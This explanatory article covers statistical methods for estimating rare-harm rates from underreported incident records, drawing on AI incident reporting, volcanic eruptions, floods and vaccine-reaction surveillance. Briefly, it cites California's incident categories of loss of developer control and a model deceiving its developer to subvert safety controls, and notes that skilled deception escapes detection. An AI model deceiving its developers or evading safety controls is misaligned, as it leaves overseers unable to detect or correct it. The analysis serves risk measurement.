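# Estimating how often rare serious AI harms occur from incomplete incident records

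## From a count of reports to a rate

Incident records are often the only evidence of how frequently a rare and serious harm occurs. Doctors report suspected vaccine reactions, airlines log near misses, and governments have begun to collect reports about AI. The website of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, links to a portal where AI developers and members of the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents" under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Such records contain only what somebody noticed, judged serious enough and wrote down. A regulator or developer who finds no entry for a harm then has to decide whether it is rare or has occurred without being recorded.

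The rate to be estimated, λ, is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Its denominator is exposure, E, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, doses given or conversations held. Twelve reports from a million conversations give a rate a thousand times higher than twelve from a billion. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) therefore lists denominators among the data that any credible test of AI risk would need. Each λ applies to a particular harm class, a kind of harm counted as one, such as chatbot-linked suicides.

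An event can be missing from the record because it fell below the reporting threshold, which is the size, severity or legal test an event must meet before anyone has to record it. California's threshold, as the National Law Review summarises it, covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of developer control that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control but hurts nobody, the event may meet none of these tests, in which case the Act doesn't require a report.

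Other events meet the threshold, but nobody notices them. Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline never begins for an incident that no one discovers. Sometimes people notice an event but don't report it, because they fear liability, doubt that the AI system was the cause, or have never heard of the portal. Strictly, underreporting means missing events in these two ways when they meet the threshold. A high threshold instead narrows the harm class that λ describes.

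The reporting probability, p, is the chance that an event enters the record. For events above the threshold, p is the chance that someone notices the event times the chance that someone who has noticed it reports it. If people notice half of all events and report a tenth of those, p is 0.05. If they reported every event they noticed, p would rise only to 0.5. Raising it further would require active search, which means looking through a defined set of logs, patients or test runs for every event in it.

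### Why counts cannot separate the rate from the reporting

Suppose that harmful events follow a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. Cut the exposure into very thin slices, such as single conversations. Each slice has a tiny chance λ of containing an event, and a chance λp of containing an event that also reaches the record. The recorded events therefore form a Poisson process of their own, with the lower rate λp, and over exposure E the expected number of reports is

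μ = λEp.

The probability of exactly k reports is μ^k exp(−μ)/k!, which is exp(−μ) when k = 0. Statisticians call the step from events to reports "thinning". It requires that every event have the same chance of being recorded, independently of the others, as *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) states.

λ and p appear in the formula only as a product. Five reports are what one would expect from 10 events of which half reach the record, and equally from 500 events of which one in a hundred does. More data of the same sort are no help, because the two situations generate identical distributions of reports however long the record runs. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) treats this as the central difficulty of the common approach in which a regression predicts p from features of each place or group.

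*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) describes this problem in American crime statistics. Federal law requires colleges to publish the number of sexual assaults that people report to them. Between 2014 and 2018, the total across nearly 2,000 institutions grew by almost half, while the student population barely changed. The totals are consistent with either a rise in assaults, which would be bad news, or a greater willingness to report them, which would be good news.

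A Bayesian analysis fails badly if it gives both λ and p vague priors. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and a vague one expresses ignorance. Bradshaw and Blei cite a 1998 result by Moreno and Girón showing that with p uniform between 0 and 1 and a standard "uninformative" prior on λ, the expected value of λ after seeing the data is infinite. This happens because values of p close to zero allow enormous values of λ.

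So the information has to come from outside the counts. Bradshaw and Blei used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of people about crimes, including crimes they didn't report to the police, to conclude that reporting rates had probably risen. A subset of events with complete recording would also work, as would a comparison of two overlapping lists (capture–recapture, explained in the section on vaccine reactions).

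Duplicate reports can also be used to estimate how readily people report incidents, as *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) does with reports from residents. The first report establishes that an incident exists, and the rate of further reports while it lasts gives the reporting rate. If that rate is r per day, an incident that lasts T days goes unreported with probability exp(−rT). The method requires harms that persist and that several people can observe independently, so it is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot.

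Some analysts have tried to estimate p from how the counts vary over time. When one period's events carry over into the next, as infections do, successive counts are correlated, and random thinning weakens the correlation in proportion to p. This method works only if the analyst knows what the correlation would have been with full reporting. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that p is no longer identifiable once the analyst relaxes the assumed form of the dependence between periods. The method can't be used for harms that occur independently, because their counts would be uncorrelated even with full reporting.

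### Bounds from an empty or nearly empty record

Even without an estimate of λ, an empty record can rule out high values of it, provided that something is known about p. The usual summary is the 95% upper bound: the highest rate that would still produce a count as low as the observed one at least 5% of the time. For a count of zero, that means solving

exp(−λEp) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives λEp = 3.0 (2.996 before rounding), and hence

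λ = 3.0/(Ep).

With p = 1 this is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it to surgeons. If none of n patients has had an event, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3 in n. The derivation for patients differs slightly. If each patient's risk is r, the probability that none of them has the event is (1 − r)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives an r very close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Even at n = 20, the rule gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Across the series, the bound ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

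A surgeon who follows up every patient can reasonably take p to be 1, but nobody can do that for a public record of AI harms. If a chatbot has held 2 billion conversations with no recorded death, and every death reaches the record, the upper bound is 3.0/2, or 1.5 deaths per billion conversations. If only one in a hundred deaths reaches the record, the bound is 150 per billion. At that rate, we would expect 300 deaths and three reports from the 2 billion conversations, with a one in twenty chance of no reports at all.

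A few reports change only the numerator. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a teaching table by Hanley, lists the exact values. Each is the μ at which the observed count or a lower one has a probability of exactly 5%. Applied to the same 2 billion conversations, they give:

| Reports | Numerator | Bound per billion, p = 1 | Bound per billion, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
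| 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 150 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.37 | 237 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.15 | 315 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3.88 | 388 |

The first report raises the bound by 58%, while lowering p from 1 to 0.01 raises it a hundredfold. When a record shows few or no events of the kind in question, most of the effort in interpreting it should therefore go into estimating p. The rows below the first also assume that each report describes a real event that the AI system caused.

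In practice p is known only as a range, so the bound is also a range. If the evidence puts p between 0.01 and 0.2, the bound for the empty record lies between 7.5 and 150 per billion. The safe claim is 150 per billion, which comes from the lowest p that the evidence allows. If the evidence cannot exclude a p of zero, there is no upper bound. Srivastava and Sah recommend the same kind of reasoning for comparing more and less automated AI systems, with an interval for the true difference that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

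The lowest plausible p is usually an estimate with its own error. Suppose a survey supplies a floor for p with 95% confidence. The combined bound can fail because the floor is too high or because there were no reports by chance, each with a probability of up to 5%, so the guaranteed confidence drops to 90%. To keep it at 95%, one can split the allowed error equally, using a floor with 97.5% confidence and a numerator of 3.69, Hanley's figure for a zero count at that level.

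We can also use the equation to learn about p from a count of zero reports if λ is known from another source. Bradshaw and Blei found no reported assaults in 42% of the yearly college records they analysed, including some from colleges with as many as 36,000 students. They used the victimisation survey to set a starting assumption centred on 4.1 assaults per 1,000 people a year. At that rate, 36,000 students would suffer about 148 assaults a year, and the chance of no reports would be less than 5% unless p were below about 2%. Either such a campus has an assault rate far below the survey estimate, or hardly anyone there reports assaults.

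### An upper bound is a poor estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make tissues visible, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk, while the best-fitting estimate is zero. Neither number helps much in choosing between the agents. The new agent would need 2,000 patients without a reaction just for its upper bound to match the old agent's rate.

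An upper bound that looks cautious can understate a risk when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The paper's own estimate of 1 in 14,000, which drew on expert advice about the test, gives 5.3%. The cautious bound on false positives made her risk look smaller. A developer makes the same mistake when it argues that a new model is safer than an old one by treating the upper bound on the old model's rate of harm as the rate itself.

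Adding bounds together also distorts them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic when one combines probabilities. If ten harm classes each have no reports and the same E and p, each has a bound of 3.0/(Ep), and the ten bounds sum to 30/(Ep). But the pooled record also has no reports, so the bound on the total rate is 3.0/(Ep).

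### How much silence should change a belief

In practice, we often have to decide which of two accounts to believe. Suppose an AI system is either dangerous and would have caused 10 events by now, or harmless and has caused none. If each event has probability p = 0.05 of being reported, the dangerous system would have produced 0.5 reports on average, and the record would be empty with probability exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The record would certainly be empty if the system were harmless. By Bayes' rule, an empty record therefore multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 0.61. Someone who initially thought the probability of danger was 50% should lower it to 38%, and someone who started at 10% should lower it to about 6%.

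With p = 0.5, the probability of seeing no reports would have been exp(−5), or 0.007, and the person who began at 50% would drop below 1%. In general, the odds are multiplied by exp(−ΔEp), where Δ is the gap between the two rates. To cut the odds tenfold, the expected number of reports must be 2.3 higher for the dangerous system than for the safe one. At p = 0.05, that requires 46 more expected harmful events.

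Uncertainty about p makes an absence of reports even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. For 10 events, the probability of no reports is 0.61 in the first case and 0.007 in the second, which average to 0.31. Putting the average p of 0.275 into the formula instead gives 0.06. This shortcut overstates the evidence about fivefold, because most of the chance of seeing no reports from a dangerous system comes from the case in which reporting is poor.

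The prior, or starting belief, also strongly affects the estimate. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues tried a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk fell to 0.022%, and there was a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Under priors that statisticians regard as uninformative, this 95% bound ranged from nearly zero to 1.8%. When no events have been observed, there is too little data to override the prior, so whoever makes the claim has to defend the prior openly. That is harder for a new kind of AI harm, which may have no earlier equivalent to base a prior on.

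### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that events are independent, and AI harms may well not be. One faulty release can hurt twenty people in a week. If all events come in clusters of twenty and every event is recorded, an empty record bounds the rate of clusters at 3/E, so the bound on the event rate rises from 3/E to 60/E. When p is 0.05 and victims report separately, the bound rises less, from 60/E to 94/E, because a cluster of twenty has a 64% chance of leaving at least one report. But if a single decision, say by one company's lawyers, determines whether a whole cluster is recorded, the bound rises by the full factor of twenty, from 60/E to 1,200/E.

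A constant rate is an equally strong assumption for products that change every few months. When λ varies, the bound applies to its average over the exposure so far. If 100 million of the 2 billion conversations took place with the newest model, the empty record limits that model's rate only to 30 deaths per billion conversations, twenty times the pooled figure, even with complete recording. Averaging can also hide a higher risk to some users. If the danger is confined to the 1% of conversations in which the user is in crisis, the bound for those conversations is 150 deaths per billion. The most recent exposure is even weaker evidence because of reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the record. The section on AI agents describes a correction for this delay.

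The last assumption is that p does not depend on the event. If it differs from event to event, the p in the formula becomes an average over all events, including those that nobody has seen. Srivastava and Sah note that collections such as the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, are more likely to capture highly visible events. If half of all events are conspicuous, with a p of 0.5, and half are obscure, with a p of 0.01, the true average is 0.255. An analyst who measured p only on conspicuous events would then set the bound at about half its correct value. If the mix is unknown, nearly all events could be obscure, so only the bound at p = 0.01 is safe.

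For some harms, the event itself lowers p. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls, which the developer discovers only if the deception fails. An estimate of p based on the clumsy attempts developers have caught will be too high for skilled attempts, so the resulting bound on the rate of skilled attempts will be too low.

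## Large eruptions and floods in geological and written archives

In geological archives, the probability p that an event is recorded rises with the size of the event and has risen over time, so a single value of p describes these archives poorly. Anyone can look up almost any sizeable eruption of the past forty years, but a modest eruption in the year 900 is known only if a literate witness recorded it or an ash layer survived until a geologist found it. Because volcanologists and hydrologists know the direction in which p varies, they can estimate rates from records that consist mostly of gaps, even for eruptions that happen once in many thousands of years.

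### How the eruption record thins with age

LaMEVE, the Large Magnitude Explosive Volcanic Eruptions database, compiles the sizes and dates of eruptions over roughly the last 2.6 million years. Its measure of size is magnitude,

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7,

so each whole step means ten times as much erupted material. The database starts at M4, which is 100 million tonnes. An eruption of M8, or 1,000 gigatonnes, counts as a super-eruption. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, worked from the 1,379 entries dated to the past 100,000 years.

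A running total of the eruptions in the database, plotted against time, curves upwards towards the present. It would be a straight line if the world's volcanoes erupted at a steady rate and every eruption were recorded. Rougier, Sparks and Cashman (2016), in *Global recording rates for large eruptions*, studied this curve for stratovolcanoes (steep cones of layered lava and ash) between 1050 and 2014. They estimated that eruptions of magnitude 4 or above now occur about once every two years. At that rate, the period would have produced about 480 of them, but the database contains 184.

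Most of the missing eruptions are old. With 95% confidence, the database contains fewer than half of the eruptions before 1600 and fewer than a fifth of those before 1100, and it is probably incomplete even for the 1800s. Recording improved abruptly around 1550. An earlier catalogue of volcanoes cited in the paper attributes this to printing and to the Spanish and Portuguese voyages, which brought European record-keeping to Latin America and much of the western Pacific.

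Most of the missing eruptions are probably also small. The paper's attempt to show this directly failed because only 42 of the 184 eruptions reached M5, which left the estimates too uncertain to rely on. The 2018 paper, which used the longer record, found that the curves for eruptions of different sizes bend at different dates.

Analysts can use these bends to locate the threshold of completeness, the smallest size above which the record includes every event in a given region and period. For eruptions, this threshold is lower in more recent periods. Analysts have to infer it from the record, unlike the reporting threshold in the previous section, which someone sets in advance.

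### A likelihood in which recording depends on size and date

Let λ be the yearly rate of all eruptions above some minimum size, f(m) the probability density of their magnitudes, and p(m, t) the probability that an eruption of magnitude m at date t is in the database. Thinning works as before, except that the share of events removed now varies. Recorded eruptions form a Poisson process with intensity λ f(m) p(m, t), so the likelihood of a record with eruptions of magnitudes mᵢ at dates tᵢ is

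L = exp(−∬ λ f(m) p(m, t) dm dt) × ∏ λ f(mᵢ) p(mᵢ, tᵢ).

The double integral is the total number of recorded eruptions the model predicts, so the exponential lowers the likelihood of any model that predicts many more than the database contains. The product raises the likelihood of models that assign high intensity to the sizes and dates of the recorded eruptions.

As in the simpler formula, λ and p appear only as a product. Volcanologists separate them with two outside assumptions: that p has been 1 in the recent past, and that λ has been constant. The recent record then gives λ, and any shortfall in earlier centuries must be due to p. Suppose a medieval century has five recorded eruptions. At the recent rate of one eruption every two years, there should have been 50, so the estimate of p for that century is 10%.

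If volcanoes really were quieter in that century, this method would wrongly count the difference as missing records. Rougier and colleagues point out that if p is free to vary, nobody can test whether λ was constant.

Estimating p separately for each century gives erratic results, so analysts also constrain how it changes over time. In one earlier formula, p rises smoothly from 0 at some date t₀ to 1 at the present date T, as ((t − t₀)/(T − t₀))^b, where b controls how late most of the improvement came. In another, p jumps from a low constant value to 1 at a single date. The 2016 paper required only that p never fall from one century to the next and that it equal 1 from 1980 onwards. This looser constraint allows both gradual improvement and jumps, but it produces wide intervals. The paper pooled all magnitudes above M4 on the grounds that historical size estimates were too unreliable to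 model, so its p depends only on date.

### How often super-eruptions happen

For their 2018 estimate, Rougier and colleagues avoided modelling p for most of the record by discarding the incomplete part. They sorted eruptions into bins one magnitude wide, plotted the running total for each, and judged by eye the date after which the line looked straight. They kept only the eruptions since that date and took p to be 1 for them, so the rate in each bin is the number of eruptions divided by the number of years. For magnitudes below 7.5, most of the remaining entries come from the last 2,000 years. Discarding so much data widens the intervals, but they preferred this to a precise estimate with a downward bias.

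The method doesn't work for the largest eruptions, which are so rare that a short complete period contains too few of them to be useful. For M7.5 and above, the team used the full 100,000-year record, even though long gaps suggested missing entries. The database has four eruptions between M7.5 and M8.5 in that record, while a smooth curve through the other bins implied about twelve. The team therefore treated the recorded number as a minimum. They also allowed for up to two eruptions in the bin below belonging in this one, since geologists tend to underestimate the volume of very large eruptions.

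They connected the bins by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a two-parameter curve that statisticians use for the upper end of a distribution, and cut it off at M9.3. For eruptions of M8 or more, the curve gave a return period (the average wait between eruptions) of 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. This corresponds to a chance of about 0.6% per century.

Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer's previous estimate, published in 2004, was 45,000 to 714,000 years. The two ranges barely overlap. They used 42 eruptions of at least M8 from the past 36 million years. That is an average of one eruption per 860,000 years, but erosion and burial have probably removed many deposits over that time, and nobody has a good estimate of how many. The period also includes episodes of unusually intense volcanism, so a single average may not describe the present.

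Shortening the window changed the result, and so did letting smaller eruptions inform the estimate for larger ones. At one per 17,000 years, we would expect about six eruptions of M8 or more in 100,000 years, which is more than the database contains in the whole range from M7.5 to M8.5. The central estimate therefore rests on the assumptions that geologists have yet to identify some large eruptions and that super-eruptions follow the same smooth curve as the rest. The authors acknowledge that smaller eruptions are a poor guide to super-eruptions if the two arise by different mechanisms. At the upper end of the interval, 48,000 years, we would expect only about two eruptions of M8 or more in 100,000 years.

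Other choices mattered less. Reading the M8 rate by eye from the binned data gave a return period of about 20,000 years, so the main estimate depended little on the fitted curve. Moving the cut-off at M9.3 had no visible effect below M8.5. A constant λ is harder to defend over 100,000 years, because melting ice sheets relieve pressure on the rock beneath and can set off eruptions. According to the paper, however, the eruptions it included from before the last few thousand years happened at low and middle latitudes, where this effect is weak or absent.

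The placement of magnitude bins may have affected the estimated rates of medium eruptions. Sheldrake and Caricchi (2017), in *Regional variability in the frequency and magnitude of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, also adjusted for missing records and found higher rates of smaller eruptions than earlier studies had. Their results imply an M7 eruption about every 420 years, compared with every 1,200 years in Rougier and colleagues. Volcanologists often round magnitudes to the nearest whole number, but Sheldrake and Caricchi's bins began at whole numbers. A bin from 5 to 6 therefore gains M4.7 eruptions rounded up to 5 and loses M5.7 eruptions rounded up to 6. Since M4.7 eruptions are much more common, the bin's count is too high. Rougier's team centred its bins on whole numbers and suspects that this explains part of the difference.

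### Extrapolating from medium events to large ones

Where large events are too rare to count, analysts often extend the pattern of the smaller ones. The usual pattern is a power law, in which the rate of events of size x or more is

λ(x) = C x^(−α).

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope −α. Magnitude is already a logarithm, so each one-unit increase in M divides the rate by 10^α. A smaller α means a flatter line and a larger share of large events.

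Rougier's team estimates that there is one eruption of at least M5 every 14 years and one of at least M6 every 110 years. The ratio is 7.9, which makes α about 0.90. Extending this power law as a straight line gives an M7 eruption every 860 years and an M8 every 6,800. The team's curve steepens as size increases and puts M8 at 17,000 years, so the straight line makes super-eruptions two and a half times as frequent. The team checked that its method returns a straight line from artificial data that follows one, so the steepening comes from the eruption data. A power law based on well-recorded medium events can therefore be misleading for events two magnitudes larger.

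Missing small events further distort extrapolation by making large events seem more frequent. Suppose that eruptions of at least M5 happen every 10 years and those of at least M6 every 100. With α exactly 1, the return period grows tenfold with each step in magnitude, so an M8 happens every 10,000 years. If the record contains all eruptions of M6 or more but only half of the total from M5 up, it shows one M5+ eruption every 20 years. The ratio between the two return periods falls from 10 to 5, and an analyst who extends the line estimates that an M8 happens every 100 × 5 × 5, or 2,500, years.

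| Share of M5+ eruptions recorded | Apparent M5+ return period | Fitted α | Extrapolated M8 return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 years | 1.00 | 10,000 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 0.70 | 2,500 years |
| 20% | 50 years | 0.30 | 400 years |

If the record contains only a share q of the M5+ eruptions, the extrapolation overstates the M8 rate by a factor of 1/q². The factor is squared because the line's slope is set by the one step from M5 to M6 and then applied over the two steps from M6 to M8. Missing small eruptions therefore make large ones look more common, even though the large ones are counted correctly. Fitting the line only to magnitudes for which the record is complete avoids this error.

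### Earthquakes under a growing network of sensors

When the detection threshold falls over time, setting one cut-off high enough for the years with the poorest detection is safe, but it throws away good data from later years. *Inference for extreme earthquake magnitudes accounting for a time-varying measurement process* (Varty, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem using earthquakes that gas extraction has caused around Groningen in the Netherlands. These quakes are small but shallow, so they can damage buildings, and the Dutch meteorological institute has kept adding sensors to detect more of them.

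The institute's stated threshold of completeness was magnitude 1.5 for the whole period, which, allowing for rounding, left 311 usable earthquakes between 1995 and 2019. The study instead let the threshold fall over time and searched for the best path. It scored each candidate by how far the earthquakes above it departed from a fitted generalised Pareto curve, after allowing for the curve's uncertainty. A threshold that is too low includes years with missing earthquakes, which worsens the fit. The score also worsens if the threshold is too high, because the curve is uncertain when few earthquakes remain.

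The best path fell from 1.15 to 0.76, and about 702 earthquakes lay above it. The search used only the catalogue, yet the fall it found agrees with the dates when engineers installed the sensors. It could not determine exactly how the change progressed within the installation period.

The new threshold added 391 small earthquakes, which made the estimated curve as precise as 509 more earthquakes above the old threshold would have. They also changed the conclusion about large earthquakes. The original 311 events were compatible with the Gutenberg–Richter law, the straight-line power law of seismology, which has no upper limit on magnitude. The larger set suggested a finite maximum and smaller magnitudes for the rarest earthquakes. The evidence for a maximum is moderate, because the 95% interval for the parameter that governs it only just excludes the unlimited case and a second test gave a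 p-value of 0.064.

Varty and colleagues also fitted a curve to simulated data with a threshold deliberately set too low. The largest simulated earthquakes were bigger than the curve predicted, the opposite of the error in the eruption table. Missing small events can only flatten a straight line, but they can make a curve with a second parameter bend down too early. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model, so an analyst can't assume that incomplete data will lead to a cautious estimate.

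### When lost events do no harm

Lists of historical wars have the same problem, since chroniclers must have left many out. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on the statistics of extreme events, has tested how much this matters by deleting 30% of the wars and checking whether the estimated pattern of large ones changes.

Deleting a random 30% of the wars is thinning with a constant p of 0.7. It removes the same share of wars at every size, so the pattern has to persist, apart from sampling error. The fitted α stays the same on average, and its standard error grows by about a fifth. The rate of wars drops by 30%, but anyone who knows p can correct this by dividing by 0.7. Passing the test shows that the estimate doesn't depend on a handful of particular wars, but not what would happen if the omissions were related to size.

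In the eruption example, suppose the 30% of M5+ eruptions missing from the record were all smaller than M6. The ratio between the return periods would fall from 10 to 7, and the extrapolated return period for M8 would be 4,900 years instead of 10,000. The same proportion of lost events now roughly doubles the estimated rate of the largest eruptions. If the missing eruptions were all below M5, the estimate would not change, because the calculation uses no data from that range.

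Missing the largest events is a more serious problem than missing small ones. A war may be absent from the record because it was so severe that it killed the people who would have written about it, and a fit to the surviving records would then understate how often large wars occur. Losses that depend on date can create a false trend even when they don't distort the distribution of sizes. If the true rate of war was constant, a list that omits half of ancient wars of every size but no modern ones would make war appear to have doubled in frequency.

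A more demanding version of Taleb's test would delete the kinds of wars that plausibly went missing from the records, such as small wars from early centuries or all wars from a region whose archives burned. If the estimate stayed about the same, incomplete records would be much less of a worry.

### Floods that somebody would have noticed

Hydrologists have a formal method for using periods with no recorded events. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, which the US Geological Survey publishes as Bulletin 17C, sets out how American engineers should estimate the chance of a large flood. The basic data are each year's highest flow at a gauging station. Gauge records often go back only a few decades, so engineers following the guidelines add older evidence from newspapers, river sediments, marks on bridges and scars on trees.

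For each year before a river gauge was installed, engineers estimate a perception threshold, which is the smallest flood that would have left evidence an investigator could find today. The threshold depends on who lived by the river and what could preserve a trace, not on the floods that occurred. It is usually higher for earlier years, and far enough back only catastrophic floods would have left evidence that can still be found.

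A year without a recorded flood then becomes a censored observation, meaning that its highest flow is known only to lie between zero and the perception threshold. A century of such years is therefore evidence only about floods that someone would have recorded. If nobody knows whether even a huge flood in a given year would have left a trace, the guideline sets the threshold to infinity, and that year contributes no information.

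Let F(x) be the probability that a year's highest flow is x or less. A gauged year contributes the probability density at the measured flow to the likelihood. A quiet year with perception threshold T contributes F(T). A year in which a flood is known to have exceeded T by an unknown amount contributes 1 − F(T).

Suppose that a town's gauge has run for 50 years and measured one flood above the level at which water enters the streets. Let r be the yearly chance of such a flood. Leaving out constants, the likelihood from the gauge alone is

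r(1 − r)^49,

which is highest at r = 1/50, or 2% a year. The town also has a century of council minutes from before the gauge, with no mention of a flood. If the council would have minuted any water in the streets, each of those years adds a factor of (1 − r). The likelihood becomes r(1 − r)^149, and the best estimate drops to 1/150.

Now suppose that the council bothered to minute only disasters, and that one street flood in ten is a disaster. A year without an entry then has probability 1 − 0.1r, and the likelihood is

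r(1 − r)^49 × (1 − 0.1r)^100.

The likelihood peaks at a rate of about 1/60 per year. The century with no recorded flood counts as ten years of observation, because the minutes would have recorded only a tenth of such floods. The upper bounds below are 4.74, the previous section's numerator for a single report, divided by 50, 150 and 60 years.

| What the minutes would have mentioned | Best estimate of r | 95% upper bound |
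|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the century is left out | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Every flood in the streets | 0.67% | 3.2% |
| Only disasters, one flood in ten | 1.7% | 7.9% |

The council recorded only disastrous floods. An engineer who assumed it had recorded every flood would estimate the chance of a flood at well under half of what the evidence supports.

Bulletin 17C gives real cases of both kinds of evidence. On the Big Sandy River at Bruceton, Tennessee, three floods are known to have exceeded 18,000 cubic feet per second between 1895 and 1929, before the gauge existed. This period adds 35 years to the record, and the 32 years without such a flood count as years below that level. Along the North Platte River in Wyoming, geologists examined undisturbed river terraces and concluded that no flood had exceeded 45,000 cubic feet per second in 7,000 years. The zero-count bound then implies that such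 floods occur no more than about once in 2,300 years. The terraces give no direct evidence about a flood of 30,000 cubic feet per second, which would still be 50% larger than the largest the gauge has measured.

The quiet period also needs a starting date. Starting it at the first recorded flood makes the period too short and the estimated rate too high, because the archive may have been able to record floods long before that one happened. Lucas, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive uncertainty framework for historical flood frequency analysis*, describe a correction that moves the start back by the average gap between floods. If the first known flood came 200 years before the end of the record, and four floods exceeded the threshold in that time, the average gap is 50 years and the period becomes 250 years. The estimated rate falls from one flood in 50 years to one in about 62.

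The perception threshold is harder to determine because it depends on what people long ago thought worth writing about. Lucas and colleagues treated both the threshold and the starting date as unknown in a study of the Rhône at Beaucaire in southern France, which has measurements since 1816 and accounts of 13 earlier floods going back to 1500. Adding the old floods narrowed the estimates for floods expected once in 100 or 1,000 years, even when the analysis used only the number of old floods, not their sizes. Treating the threshold as known exactly made those estimates look noticeably more certain than they were, while an error in the starting date mattered much less. In the example of the town, if we don't know what the council thought worth recording, its silent century could count as anything from ten to a hundred years of observation.

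## Vaccine reactions in a voluntary reporting system

Volcanologists have to infer p from the eruption record, but vaccine researchers can measure it. Many people who react to a vaccine have detailed medical records, which researchers can search for reactions that nobody reported. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly run a national voluntary reporting system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which began in 1990. Estimates of p for VAERS range from under 1% to 76%, depending on the reaction, the vaccine and how much attention both were getting.

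### What enters VAERS

VAERS relies on passive reporting. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that anyone can submit a report, including patients and their families, and that the law requires health-care providers and manufacturers to report certain events. People are asked to report any clinically important event after a vaccination, even if they aren't sure the vaccine caused it.

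Zhou, Pool and colleagues (2003), in *Surveillance for Safety After Immunization*, counted 128,717 reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) between 1991 and 2001. The most common complaints were fever, rashes and reactions at the injection site. Of all reports, 14.2% were serious, which in US regulations means death, life-threatening illness, a hospital stay or permanent disability. VAERS staff ask for medical records in the serious cases.

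Doses are a natural measure of exposure because manufacturers know how many they have shipped. They shipped more than 1.9 billion over those eleven years, after subtracting returns. For the 27 vaccine types with the most reports, this works out to 11.4 reports per 100,000 doses. Some shipped doses expire unused, so E is slightly too large, which makes the rate slightly too low.

Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Alaska averaged 113 reports a year per million residents and Alabama averaged 28, but vaccines are very unlikely to be four times as harmful in Alaska.

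### Comparing reports with medical records

Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, estimated p for two serious conditions, anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS). Anaphylaxis is a sudden and potentially fatal allergic reaction. In GBS, the immune system attacks the nerves, usually days or weeks after the trigger.

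They took the true rates from studies from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a group of health-care organisations whose electronic records show who received a vaccine and who fell ill. Researchers search these records for relevant diagnostic codes and, in most of the studies, read the patients' charts to confirm the diagnosis. They estimated p by dividing VAERS reports per dose by Datalink cases per dose.

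| Condition and vaccine | Datalink cases per million doses | VAERS reports per million doses | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, influenza | 1.53 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis, pneumococcal | 2.86 | 0.38–0.77 | 13–27% |
| Anaphylaxis, chickenpox | 5.77 | 1.20 | 21% |
| Anaphylaxis, shingles | 6.58 | 1.60 | 24% |
| Anaphylaxis, human papillomavirus (HPV) | 2.58 | 0.63 | 24% |
| Anaphylaxis, measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | 5.14 | 1.31 | 25% |
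| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic influenza | 2.11 | 1.60 | 76% |
| GBS, 2012–13 seasonal influenza | 4.94 | 0.59 | 12% |
| GBS, 2009 pandemic influenza | 6.08 | 0.93–3.35 | 15–55% |
| GBS, HPV | 0.36 | 0.23 | 64% |

The highest values of p are the least certain because they depend on only a few Datalink cases. The 64% for GBS after HPV vaccine is based on one case among 2.8 million doses. The 95% interval for a rate based on one case extends to 5.6 times the estimate, so p could be as low as 12%. The 76% for anaphylaxis after the pandemic vaccine is based on three cases and could be as low as 26%. The estimate for influenza vaccines in general is more certain because the published rate and number of doses imply 17 cases of anaphylaxis. Allowing only for chance in that count, p is between about 8% and 22%.

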